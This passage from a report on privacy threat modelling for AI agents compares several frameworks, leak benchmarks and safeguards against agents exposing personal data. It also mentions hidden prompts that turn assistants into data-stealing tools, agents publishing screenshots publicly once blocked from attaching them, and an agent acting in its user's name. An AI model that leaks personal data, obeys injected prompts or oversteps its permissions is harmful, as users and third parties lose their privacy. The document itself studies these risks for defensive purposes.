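Many agent developers will start with a security framework. In a talk on agentic browsers, for example, Onofri recommends STRIDE, MAESTRO and an attack simulation method called PASTA, but no privacy method.

MAESTRO divides an agent into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, the toolkit used to build the agent, the infrastructure it runs on, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the ecosystem where agents interact with users and each other. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) lists roughly fifty threats by layer, then adds threats that cross layers. Only a few concern personal data, such as membership inference and leaks through logs and monitoring dashboards.

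The layers do have one advantage for privacy, since an analyst who must examine monitoring as its own layer is likely to find logs and saved error records that are missing from a data flow diagram. However, MAESTRO does not represent the people the data is about, or website operators who draw conclusions from an agent's visit. It also treats autonomy mostly as a matter of attackers changing an agent's goals, but an assistant can type the brother's diagnosis into a form while still trying to book Ana's appointment. Huang criticises LINDDUN for not modelling autonomy, but calls the framework essential for privacy in agents and recommends using it alongside others.

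*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from harm. The paper applies this method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, read and write files, browse the web, send messages and retain information. In its hypothetical example, a developer with a small booking business uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails and query the customer database.

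The analyst lists the assets worth protecting, rates how badly the business would suffer from harm to each, and draws an attack tree for each serious harm. The harm is at the top. Below it are the objectives that must all succeed, and below each objective are the ways to achieve it. An attacker can take the easiest way to each objective but needs every objective, so

likelihood of the harm = min over objectives (max over ways to achieve each one)

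With low, moderate and high as 1, 2 and 3, the risk is the likelihood times the impact.

A tree can model a threat that involves no attacker. In one of Van hamme and colleagues' cases, the developer asks OpenClaw to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. OpenClaw leaves out the "unpaid" condition and cancels every old booking, including paid ones. A faulty command is moderately likely (2), and nothing stops the agent from running it (3), so the overall likelihood is 2. With a high impact (3), the risk is 6 out of 9.

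But these accidental paths cover damage to data much better than disclosure. The team's impact table marks accidental disclosure of the developer's files and of the customer database as not applicable. This seems hard to justify after PixelLeak, which involved no attacker. An agent that answers customers' emails could also easily include one customer's booking in a reply to another. The table also has no confidentiality rating for the agent's memory, even against an attacker. Van hamme and colleagues say their assessment doesn't address privacy threat modeling, and name LINDDUN as a complement.

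Attack trees could still help with privacy because they can join steps from different data flows. Suppose the harm is that the clinic learns of skin cancer in Ana's family. The objectives are that the assistant reads her brother's email and then opens the matching guide. PRO never combines these two steps. MATRA's impact rating would have to change, though, because it measures losses to the business, and the clinic's guess about Ana's brother may cost the assistant's developer nothing.

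*Agentic AI* (2025), a simpler list from the software security foundation OWASP, describes 17 threats, nearly all of which involve an attacker. Its memory threat, for instance, covers someone planting false information in an agent's memory, but not the agent revealing true information from it. The main exception is misaligned behaviour, where an agent does something harmful in pursuit of its goal without any malicious input. OWASP's companion list of ten risks has a similar emphasis. Its announcement (OWASP, 2025) gives the example of hidden prompts that turned AI assistants into tools for silently stealing data.

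One of the 17 threats, "repudiation and untraceability", conflicts directly with LINDDUN. The danger is that nobody can trace what an agent did, so OWASP recommends signed logs that nobody can alter. Such logs would help someone like Robb, but they would also reduce his privacy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, calls this a paradox because the logs that make an agent accountable can themselves become surveillance. A hospital agent's logs, for example, may contain intimate details about patients.

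OWASP also offers a useful way to search for threats that doesn't require knowing the agent's data flows. An analyst first considers whether the agent decides its own steps, then whether it relies on stored memory, and each answer leads to a group of threats. A privacy version could also ask whether a recipient can see the agent choose between options. A yes would point towards behavioural leaks.

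### Frameworks that start with people

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, built its PANOPTIC framework from accounts of privacy attacks. *The PANOPTIC™ Privacy Threat Model* (Katcher, Ballard and colleagues, 2024) counts failures to act and harm without malicious intent as attacks, and it allows for the system itself to be the source of the threat. Ana's assistant can therefore count as a source of threat even when it is trying to help her.

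PANOPTIC has two parts. One describes the circumstances, such as the type of data and how widely it spreads. The other lists 13 kinds of activity, including notice, consent, collection and identification, each divided into more specific actions. An analyst describes a threat by combining entries from both parts. Katcher and colleagues use the example of Nomi Technologies, which tracked shoppers through their phones. The phone is a "proxy", an intermediary that acts on a person's behalf. Nomi had promised that people could opt out in shops, but the shops offered no way to do so.

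An agent is much more fully a proxy than a phone is, and several entries fit it surprisingly well. "Implicit identification" means inferring who someone is from a collection of data points. "Inherited consent" means relying on earlier consent for a use outside its original scope and context, as when an assistant takes a health note from one task into another. Another entry covers acting before a person has had a chance to influence the action, which is close to Robb's complaint about Muse.

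PANOPTIC's main weakness is that, as Liao and colleagues point out, the taxonomy doesn't provide a method for finding threats in a particular system's design. An analyst who already suspects that an agent's clicks reveal secrets can describe this as tracking through a proxy, but nothing in the taxonomy leads her to consider why the proxy chose one link over another.

NIST tried to solve this by combining PANOPTIC with LINDDUN. In NIST's *Question 2*, a worked example on genetic sequencing, analysts used LINDDUN to find abstract threats in each data flow and PANOPTIC to imagine practical attacks on the whole system. They kept an attack only if it matched a LINDDUN threat in the diagram and undermined one of NIST's privacy objectives. Every attack in the example passed this filter. The filter would be risky for agents. If Ana's assistant could leak data to a website that isn't in the diagram,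 the analyst would find no matching threat and might discard a realistic attack.

PLOT4AI is a deck of cards for identifying threats in AI projects. *PLOT4AI 2.0* (Barberá, 2025) describes its growth from 86 threats in 2022 to more than 100 in eight categories. The OECD's *PLOT4AI* entry lists privacy and data protection as one category, alongside others such as bias, safety and cybersecurity, so PLOT4AI gives privacy a more definite place than MAESTRO or OWASP's list does. Savaliya and colleagues object that its questions don't connect systematically to a system's architecture, so a team might recognise that memory can leak without working out where. On the other hand, the cards don't depend on a diagram, so a team won't miss a threat just because someone left out a data flow.

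### Judging each flow by its norms

The categories could instead be based on contextual integrity. For each information flow, the analyst would consider whether any of the theory's five parameters, such as the recipient, breaks a norm. This could catch a disclosure that is useful for the task but still inappropriate, such as giving a tenant's medical records to a landlord.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) uses the theory to test agents that work across a user's apps. It defines three kinds of failure, each based on one parameter. An agent may choose the wrong information because it appears next to the right information on the screen. It may misjudge the transmission principle when a request is vague, and answer "summarise my list" by passing on everything. Or it may disregard the recipient and send a colleague something suitable only for the family.

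Each test scenario has a set of items the agent must share, V_share, and a set it must not share, V_leak. If *a* is the content of the agent's message, the scoring is:

task completed if V_share ⊆ *a*

leak if V_leak ∩ *a* ≠ ∅

For example, the user may ask the agent to send a colleague the office supply entries from a shopping list that also contains personal items. The office supply entries belong to V_share and the personal items to V_leak.

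Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios each. Twelve agents leaked in more than half of them, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. An automated search had selected scenarios in which other models leaked, so the differences between agents are more informative than the rates themselves, which don't represent everyday use. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2% of the tasks and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.6% and leaked in 98.3%. The agents didn't see the lists, so Claude's result suggests that a model can work out many clear norms for itself.

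The three failures overlap, and about 30% of the scenarios plausibly involve more than one. The bigger difficulty is deciding what belongs in each list. Two human annotators largely agreed with the automatic scoring, but the scoring compares messages with the lists, so their agreement doesn't show that the lists are right.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes an early formal system that took its norms from legislation, and later studies in which researchers derived norms by asking people to judge invented situations. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticises attempts to fix the norms in advance, whether from law, surveys or the researchers' own judgement, and calls contextual integrity "a distant ideal". Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, similarly argue that language model researchers often borrow the theory without its fundamental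 tenets, which can lead to incorrect conclusions.

People also disagree about what violates privacy. *Say Something Else* (2026) cites research in which their views varied with their experiences and preferences, and concludes that neither fixed filters nor users' lists of secrets are enough for agents. Leaving every decision to the model isn't safe either. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) found that, in simulated conversations, actors played by language models shared information with the right people when it was needed, but also with people who weren't entitled to it.

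The number of norms grows quickly. Suppose Ana's assistant has eight possible recipients, and an analyst distinguishes ten types of information, three kinds of subject (Ana, her relatives and other people) and four transmission principles. That gives 8 × 10 × 3 × 4 = 960 combinations to judge. A few general rules, such as "nobody's health information goes to a shop", would cover most of them. The remaining cases are harder. If an insurance form asks about cancer in the family, Ana, her brother and the insurer may disagree about what the assistant should write.

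Contextual integrity therefore seems more useful for describing flows than for replacing the seven threat types. An "inappropriate flow" category would be as broad as non-compliance and give developers about as little guidance. But an analyst could write the subject, the original setting and the conditions of the transfer beside each important path in the diagram. This would take far less work than judging 960 combinations, and it would make the medical records stand out.

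### What each kind of leak needs

The verdicts in this table are judgements based on the evidence so far, not findings by the frameworks' developers. "Covered" means the existing trees would probably lead a careful analyst to the threat.

| Leak | Nearest LINDDUN type | Closest entry elsewhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural leak, such as clicking an option that matches a secret | Detecting or linking | PANOPTIC: tracking, with the agent as proxy | Needs a change in how the system is modelled |
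| Over-reading of files | Data disclosure | PANOPTIC: data collection out of scope | Covered |
| Stray copies in settings files, error records and screenshots | Data disclosure | MAESTRO: leaks through logs and monitoring | Needs a change in how the system is modelled |
| Identification by inference | Identifying | PANOPTIC: implicit identification | Needs a new example |
| Memory carried into another setting | Data disclosure | PANOPTIC: inherited consent | Needs a new characteristic |
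| Misattributed action | Non-repudiation | OWASP: repudiation and untraceability | Needs a new characteristic |

Adding an example of a behavioural leak, such as "the agent picks the option that matches something it has read", would help, but the example would apply to every website. To judge the risk on the clinic's site, the analyst also needs to know what the assistant may have read before it arrives and which options the site offers. The diagram leaves out both, but she could add them beside the arrow to the clinic, for instance as "may hold family history; site offers four guides".

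The verdict on stray copies is also disputable, since LINDDUN's diagrams already have a symbol for data stores and the data disclosure tree works well once the analyst has drawn the stores. But she has to change how she draws the diagram, working from a list of the files that the running program writes as well as from the design documents.

Analysts can look for identification by inference without a new diagram symbol, even though it happens inside the circle for the assistant program. They can compare the sources two at a time, and need only an example of what to look for, such as "the agent recognises the author of an anonymous review from details in the user's email". Neither an example nor a new threat type would be enough for secrets that emerge only across several sessions.

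Adding an example is not enough for memory, because the data disclosure tree mainly covers data, processing or exposure beyond what is necessary. When Ana applies for life insurance, a note about skin cancer in her family is highly relevant, so it could pass a test of necessity. But her brother told her in confidence, and the assistant saved the note while booking a dermatologist. A characteristic called "disclosure outside the original setting" would cover both this case and Robb's address, which the buyer received too early.

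The non-compliance category doesn't fully cover this, even though data protection law restricts the use of data for new purposes. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so Ana's own use of the note could be legal and still betray her brother's confidence. The new characteristic would make the analyst consider what the assistant should tell the insurer before the assistant has to decide, but it wouldn't settle the answer.

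Misattributed action is the hardest threat to classify. Liao and colleagues define non-repudiation as "being able to attribute a claim to an individual". This fits Robb's case, since anyone reading his account could attribute Muse's messages to him. But the remedy for the existing type is to keep fewer records, and Robb needs better ones. A separate characteristic for actions that an agent takes in its user's name would keep these remedies apart. Misattributed action could also go under interference with personal decision making, because Muse made a decision that belonged to Robb. Non-repudiation seems slightly better, since it would alert the analyst to the conflict over logs.

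### New types or new nodes?

The best argument for a new top-level type is that developers would be more likely to notice it. Everyone who uses LINDDUN sees the seven type names, but a new characteristic would be listed among roughly a hundred end nodes. A developer who saw "behavioural disclosure" next to "linking" would be much more likely to remember that clicks can leak data. A separate type for misattributed actions would also be more precise than a node under non-repudiation. LIINE4DU already has ten categories, compared with LINDDUN's seven.

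However, every new type adds work. Checking an eighth type at all three places on each of the twelve flows in Ana's diagram would add 36 cells to the original 185, an increase of nearly a fifth. The types already overlap, so an analyst would probably also record some of the same threats again under another name.

A new type would also make comparisons harder. A company that analysed its assistant under seven types last year couldn't easily tell whether a longer list of threats this year came from a worse product or from the added type. Liao and colleagues chose to extend LINDDUN partly for continuity and comparability. They also wanted to keep the support of existing tools such as OWASP's Threat Dragon, which helps teams draw diagrams and record threats. In their view, building a new framework is slow and often produces something too abstract to reuse or too specialised to apply elsewhere.

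Adding two new characteristics and a few well-chosen examples seems better than adding an eighth threat type. LINDDUN's developers have already widened data disclosure to cover excessive collection by an organisation without adding a new type. Their new tags could also make the additions easier to see, because a team that builds agents can generate a threat tree without chatbot-specific material.

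A coverage test could show whether the refined trees are enough. One group of analysts would use the trees, and another would use the same material with behavioural disclosure added as an eighth threat type. If the second group predicted many more of the real leaks, the extra cells would be worth checking.

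## How does a list of threats become a set of safeguards?

An analyst who has finished examining Ana's assistant may have listed a hundred threats but have time to address only ten. The analyst has to rank them, then find a safeguard for each one near the top. Both steps are harder for an agent than for conventional software.

### Ranking threats by measured rates

Analysts usually rank a threat by its likelihood and its impact, meaning how much harm it would do. For an agent, likelihood is harder to estimate than impact, because the agent may leak a fact on one run and keep it private on the next, even with the same request and files. By contrast, anyone who reads the code of a contact form can find out whether it sends visitors' names to an analytics company.

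*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks, such as emailing a manager an update on job candidates without mentioning one candidate's criminal record, and ran each task five times. Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code leaked information it should have withheld in 32.5% of tasks on the first run, and in 46.0% of tasks at least once in five runs. The same model in another agent program, OpenClaw, leaked in 43.6% of tasks on the first run, so an analyst has to test the whole product and can't rely on a figure for the model.

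These rates overstate how often agents leak in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing and kept only those in which another agent had already leaked. The five-run results still show that leaks were concentrated in certain tasks. If every task had the same 32.5% chance of a leak on each run, 1 − 0.675⁵ = 86% of tasks would have leaked at least once in five runs, but only 46% did. An analyst will therefore learn more from running 50 different tasks once each than from running one task 50 times.

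Suppose the developer of Ana's assistant fills a test laptop with invented files, including the brother's email, and runs 50 varied booking tasks. The assistant types the diagnosis into a form in 4 of them (8%) and opens the skin cancer guide in 30 (60%). Guo and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of such rates with the Wilson score interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

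Here *p* is the observed rate, *N* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The intervals are 3% to 19% for the typed diagnosis and 46% to 72% for the guide. Even if the assistant had never typed the diagnosis in 50 runs, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

The click is more common, but that doesn't settle which threat should rank first. On an impact scale of 1 to 3, an analyst might give the typed diagnosis a 3 and the click a 2. Multiplying by the rates gives 0.24 and 1.2, so the click ranks first. But a written diagnosis may well be ten times as harmful as the hint a click gives, which would reverse the order. It seems better to report the rate and the harm separately than to hide the judgement about harm in a single score.

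The more likely leaks are often the less harmful ones. In Guo and colleagues' tests, agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 17.1% of credit card details. Measured leak rates also go out of date, so the developer should repeat the tests whenever the model changes. *Privacy Collapse* found that even harmless further training can make a model worse at keeping memories private.

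### The missing link between threats and safeguards

In their September 2026 position paper, Bellemans and colleagues argue that researchers know a good deal about both privacy threats to generative AI and safeguards, but have developed that knowledge separately. LINDDUN's original guidance links each threat type, such as identifying, to a general strategy and then to technologies. An analyst can't use it to look up what to do about the specific cause of a threat she has found.

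Al-Momani, Boesch and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigation Lost in Translation*, tried to close this gap for conventional software. They chose 36 key nodes in the threat trees that show why a threat arises, and grouped them into ten mitigation goals. For the four goals with many possible safeguards, they drew flowcharts. An analyst first considers whether the system could use less data, then whether it could separate the data, make it less precise, or hide it, for instance by encrypting it. The early options usually reduce usefulness the least.

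The flowcharts leave out the two "soft" threat types, and some offer little choice. The one for protecting identity lists only one countermeasure. Researchers who later studied a robotaxi service tried three published selection methods, including this one. The methods identified sets of applicable technologies but gave little help in choosing between them. LINDDUN's developers have restructured the trees since 2022, so the 36 nodes no longer match them.

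Bellemans and colleagues divide the gap for generative AI into three problems. They make a recommendation for each, and a fourth about adoption.

| Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Guidance stops at broad threat types, and nobody has linked the new AI characteristics to safeguards | Link safeguards to the specific causes of threats |
| Many safeguards rest on assumptions that fail for generative AI, such as a stored record that someone can correct | State the conditions each safeguard needs, including who controls the training data, the model and the prompts, and say where no adequate safeguard exists |
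| Analysts have no sound way to order the safeguards that do apply | Discard infeasible ones first, count the costs specific to AI, and treat invented data and manipulation separately |
| Teams may not adopt or maintain the guidance | Fit it into existing threat modeling practice and keep it easy to update |

The paper proposes extending the key-node method to LINDDUN4GenAI but doesn't do it, so an analyst can't yet look up which safeguards fit a threat. Collecting less data doesn't help with the paper's main example, the personnel chatbot that invents facts, but it works well against many of an agent's leaks, because data such as the brother's email exists before the run starts. The paper's advice about feasibility is also useful, because a developer who rents another company's model can't retrain it but can control the data it receives and the actions it takes.

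### Limiting what the agent can reach

The earliest place to stop a leak is the agent's access to files and accounts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, with narrowly scoped credentials and an isolated environment for running commands. Ana's assistant might get one folder with the referral letter and a browser logged in only to the patient portal. These restrictions keep the assistant from reading files it doesn't need and limit what an attacker can steal through prompt injection.

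An agent can't leak a file it can't open, but the evidence on how much narrower access would reduce leaks overall is indirect. Goel and Gurevych found no detectable change in leaks when agents received the contents of a user's apps as structured text without screenshots. They conclude that the main cause of leaks is the amount of material from different apps that the agent has to sort through, although they didn't test agents with fewer apps. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the calendar had the highest average leak rate of any source. A developer could narrow access to it by letting an agent check whether a time is free without showing it the names of the events.

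Narrow access makes an assistant less useful, and it can backfire. In PixelLeak, agents published screenshots because they couldn't attach them in the normal way. Anyone who blocks one way of sharing files should also remove permissions that allow a worse one, such as creating public repositories. Permissions should also end with the task. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored credential can keep working long after the user meant it to expire. These measures don't protect sensitive data in the one folder the agent needs.

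### Removing irrelevant data before the run

A program can also remove data irrelevant to the task before the agent reads it. This addresses both data disclosure and behavioural leaks, because an agent can't reveal or act on data it never received. Roh and colleagues found that removing details by hand worked better than telling the agent to ignore them, but a product has to remove them automatically.

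PrivWeb, the browser add-on that Zhang and colleagues built after their interviews, is one attempt to turn threats into safeguards. Whenever the agent requests a page, a small language model on the user's own computer looks for personal data and removes it from the text or screenshot before the agent gets it. The removed data never reaches the model provider. PrivWeb blocks everything it detects unless the user allows it. For financial information, identity numbers, online identities and email addresses, it pauses the agent and asks the user. For other types, such as names and health information, it shows an option in a side panel while the agent continues.

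Experimenters tested the detection by carrying out 100 web tasks with real accounts and marking 2,189 pieces of sensitive information. PrivWeb's model, Qwen3-8B, was 75.4% accurate overall. It scored 100% on addresses and health information, but 71.1% on online identities and 63.0% on affiliations such as an employer. It took 6.4 seconds on average to check a page. An average task had 19 steps, so a check at every step would add about two minutes. A smaller model was faster but only 58.9% accurate.

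PrivWeb also can't find data in embedded PDFs or in images drawn by a page's scripts. Users could click on anything it missed, but they seldom did. Because it sorts data by type, it would treat Ana's diagnosis, which the clinic needs, the same way as her brother's. It covers only web pages, so the email in the home folder would need a separate filter.

A filter tailored to the task could work better. AirGapAgent, a 2024 system based on contextual integrity, gives a conversational agent only the data its task requires before the agent talks to anyone else. But a person or a model still has to decide what the task requires, and a mistake causes a leak if it allows too much data or a failed booking if it allows too little.

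### Separating one task from the next

If the assistant starts each task with an empty context, a fact from the dermatology booking can't affect the life insurance application unless it returns through memory. AgentTell's control runs give a rough idea of the effect. Agents that did only the second task chose the neutral option nearly three times as often as agents with a secret from an earlier task.

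Memory needs its own safeguards. *PersistBench* (2026) proposes "contextual firewalls", small programs that check whether a stored memory is relevant to the request and keep memories from one area of the user's life out of another. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking who the audience is before a memory enters the context. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) investigates a milder approach, which keeps the same memories but organizes them differently.

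All of these barriers also block useful data, so Ana would have to repeat her referral number or approve its transfer. The barriers don't stop data from mixing within a single task, and a website can still link two separate sessions through its cookies.

### Checking what goes out

The easiest way to check outgoing data is to add an instruction to the prompt, but the results are mixed. Goel and Gurevych tried three instructions on three models. One told the agent to read only what the task required, another gave it a four-point checklist, and the third made it name the recipient and the relevant norms before writing. The average leak rate, excluding tasks the agent refused, fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%. The agents also completed more tasks.

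In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) had much less success with a general instruction to preserve privacy. It changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and one of three models got worse. A procedure may work better than a general instruction. The tests also differed, since Goel and Gurevych's agents only had to write one output from information they already had, while Staab and colleagues' agents had to search a mailbox, calendar and notes over about six successive tasks.

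A separate filter on outgoing text did badly. Goel and Gurevych had another model redact each message before it was sent, which reduced leaks from 37.7% to 10.2% but cut task completion from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it removed details the recipient needed.

Defences based on contextual integrity give the checker more information. *Privacy in Action* (2025) describes PrivacyChecker, which makes the agent identify each information flow and judge it before acting. The leak rate fell from 36.08% to 7.30% with DeepSeek-R1 and from 33.06% to 8.32% with GPT-4o. In some of the remaining cases, the agent's action didn't match its judgement.

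PrivacyFlow, Staab and colleagues' system, plans the whole task first. For each item of data, it notes whose it is, where it came from and why someone collected it. It then simulates what each recipient could infer by combining the item with what they already know. For example, a hospital that is owed money can look up the patient's records to find out what a vague phrase like "medical hardship" refers to. Finally, PrivacyFlow approves the plan, blocks it or asks the user.

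The test had 986 sequences of four to eight tasks. Utility runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agent did the tasks. These are three of the six models:

| Model | Sequences with no leak | With PrivacyFlow | Utility | With PrivacyFlow | Steps where it asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.970 | 0.942 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.964 | 0.909 | 25.3% |
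| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.922 | 0.766 | 89.4% |

This is a large improvement, though about a quarter or more of the sequences still contained a leak. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens (units of text). In half of the 200 failures Staab and colleagues examined, the plan included more detail than necessary, such as a street address when a postcode would have been enough. Gemini models generated the test and a Gemini model judged the results, which may have favoured Google's models.

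PrivacyFlow gives its plan to the agent as guidance, so the agent can depart from it. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, instead put a mandatory check outside the agent's context. This kept leaks between 0% and 3.3%, and the agent scored 72.4% on ordinary tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best alternative. A company that controls the model can also train it to protect privacy. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small trained model had inappropriately revealed fewer than 5% of facts after 48 tasks in CIMemories, compared with about 26% before training. Most agent developers can't do this because they rent their models.

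None of these results shows that a check can stop a behavioural leak. The tests check for private facts in what agents write or share, and a click on the skin cancer guide contains no private text for a filter to remove. A developer could extend PrivacyFlow's simulation to clicks. The developer could also run the assistant a second time without the brother's email and stop it if it chooses a different guide. This would roughly double the computation, and ordinary variation between runs would cause false alarms.

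### Asking the user

Asking the user to approve disclosures addresses the threat of unawareness, and it helps where only she knows what she has agreed to. Staab and colleagues also scored their results counting every disclosure the user had approved as acceptable. Scored this way, the share of GPT-5.4's sequences with no leak and a utility of at least 0.5 rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. But the "user" was another language model that accepted most proposals, and GPT-5.4 asked questions at nearly nine in ten steps, so often that few people would keep reading them.

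In PrivWeb's trial, 14 participants tried the full version, a version that only notified them, and one with neither notifications nor controls. They rated the full version best at protecting personal information, with no significant increase in mental effort, and 13 preferred it for their own use. Notifications without any control caused more frustration than the full version. One participant said that if he had to supervise constantly, "I might as well do it myself." Participants could act on labels such as "personal transcript" but not on raw web code.

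The ratings show only how protected people felt, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much data the agents leaked in the trial. Approval also has limits that no interface can fix. Ana can't consent for her brother, and Spain's data protection authority lists shifting all responsibility to the user as a threat.

### Limiting memory and logs

The last safeguard is to delete notes and logs early so that less remains after the task. This addresses the threats of memory carried into another setting, stray copies and non-repudiation. *PiSAs* (2026) reports both benefits and risks of memory in systems that several people share. Memory improved task completeness by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points. With the strictest privacy prompt, it also reduced inappropriate messages between agents from 9.9% to 6.4%. But the total rate at which information became visible to the wrong people rose from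 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, because the violations had moved into the memory store, where a test of messages alone would have missed them.

Qi and colleagues recommend setting expiry dates for sensitive memories and removing personal details from logs. Deletion has to reach every copy, but Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record may survive in something the system derived from it, such as a summary. The developer also can't delete what a website or another company has already received.

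Short retention could also destroy the record that someone in Matt Robb's position needs. A developer could keep the time, the recipient and the fact that the agent acted, and delete the content after a few weeks. The remaining record would show who sent a message, but not always why.

### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard can create new threats. For example, PrivacyFlow's notes on whose data each item is would be a valuable profile if the developer stored them. The analyst should therefore add the safeguards to the diagram, check the new flows, and then repeat the test runs.

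Fifty runs may be too few to show whether the change helped. If the assistant typed the diagnosis in 4 of 50 runs before the change and 1 of 50 after it, the 95% confidence intervals are 3% to 19% and 0.4% to 10%, so the improvement could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 8% to 2%, the developer would need about 200 runs of each version.
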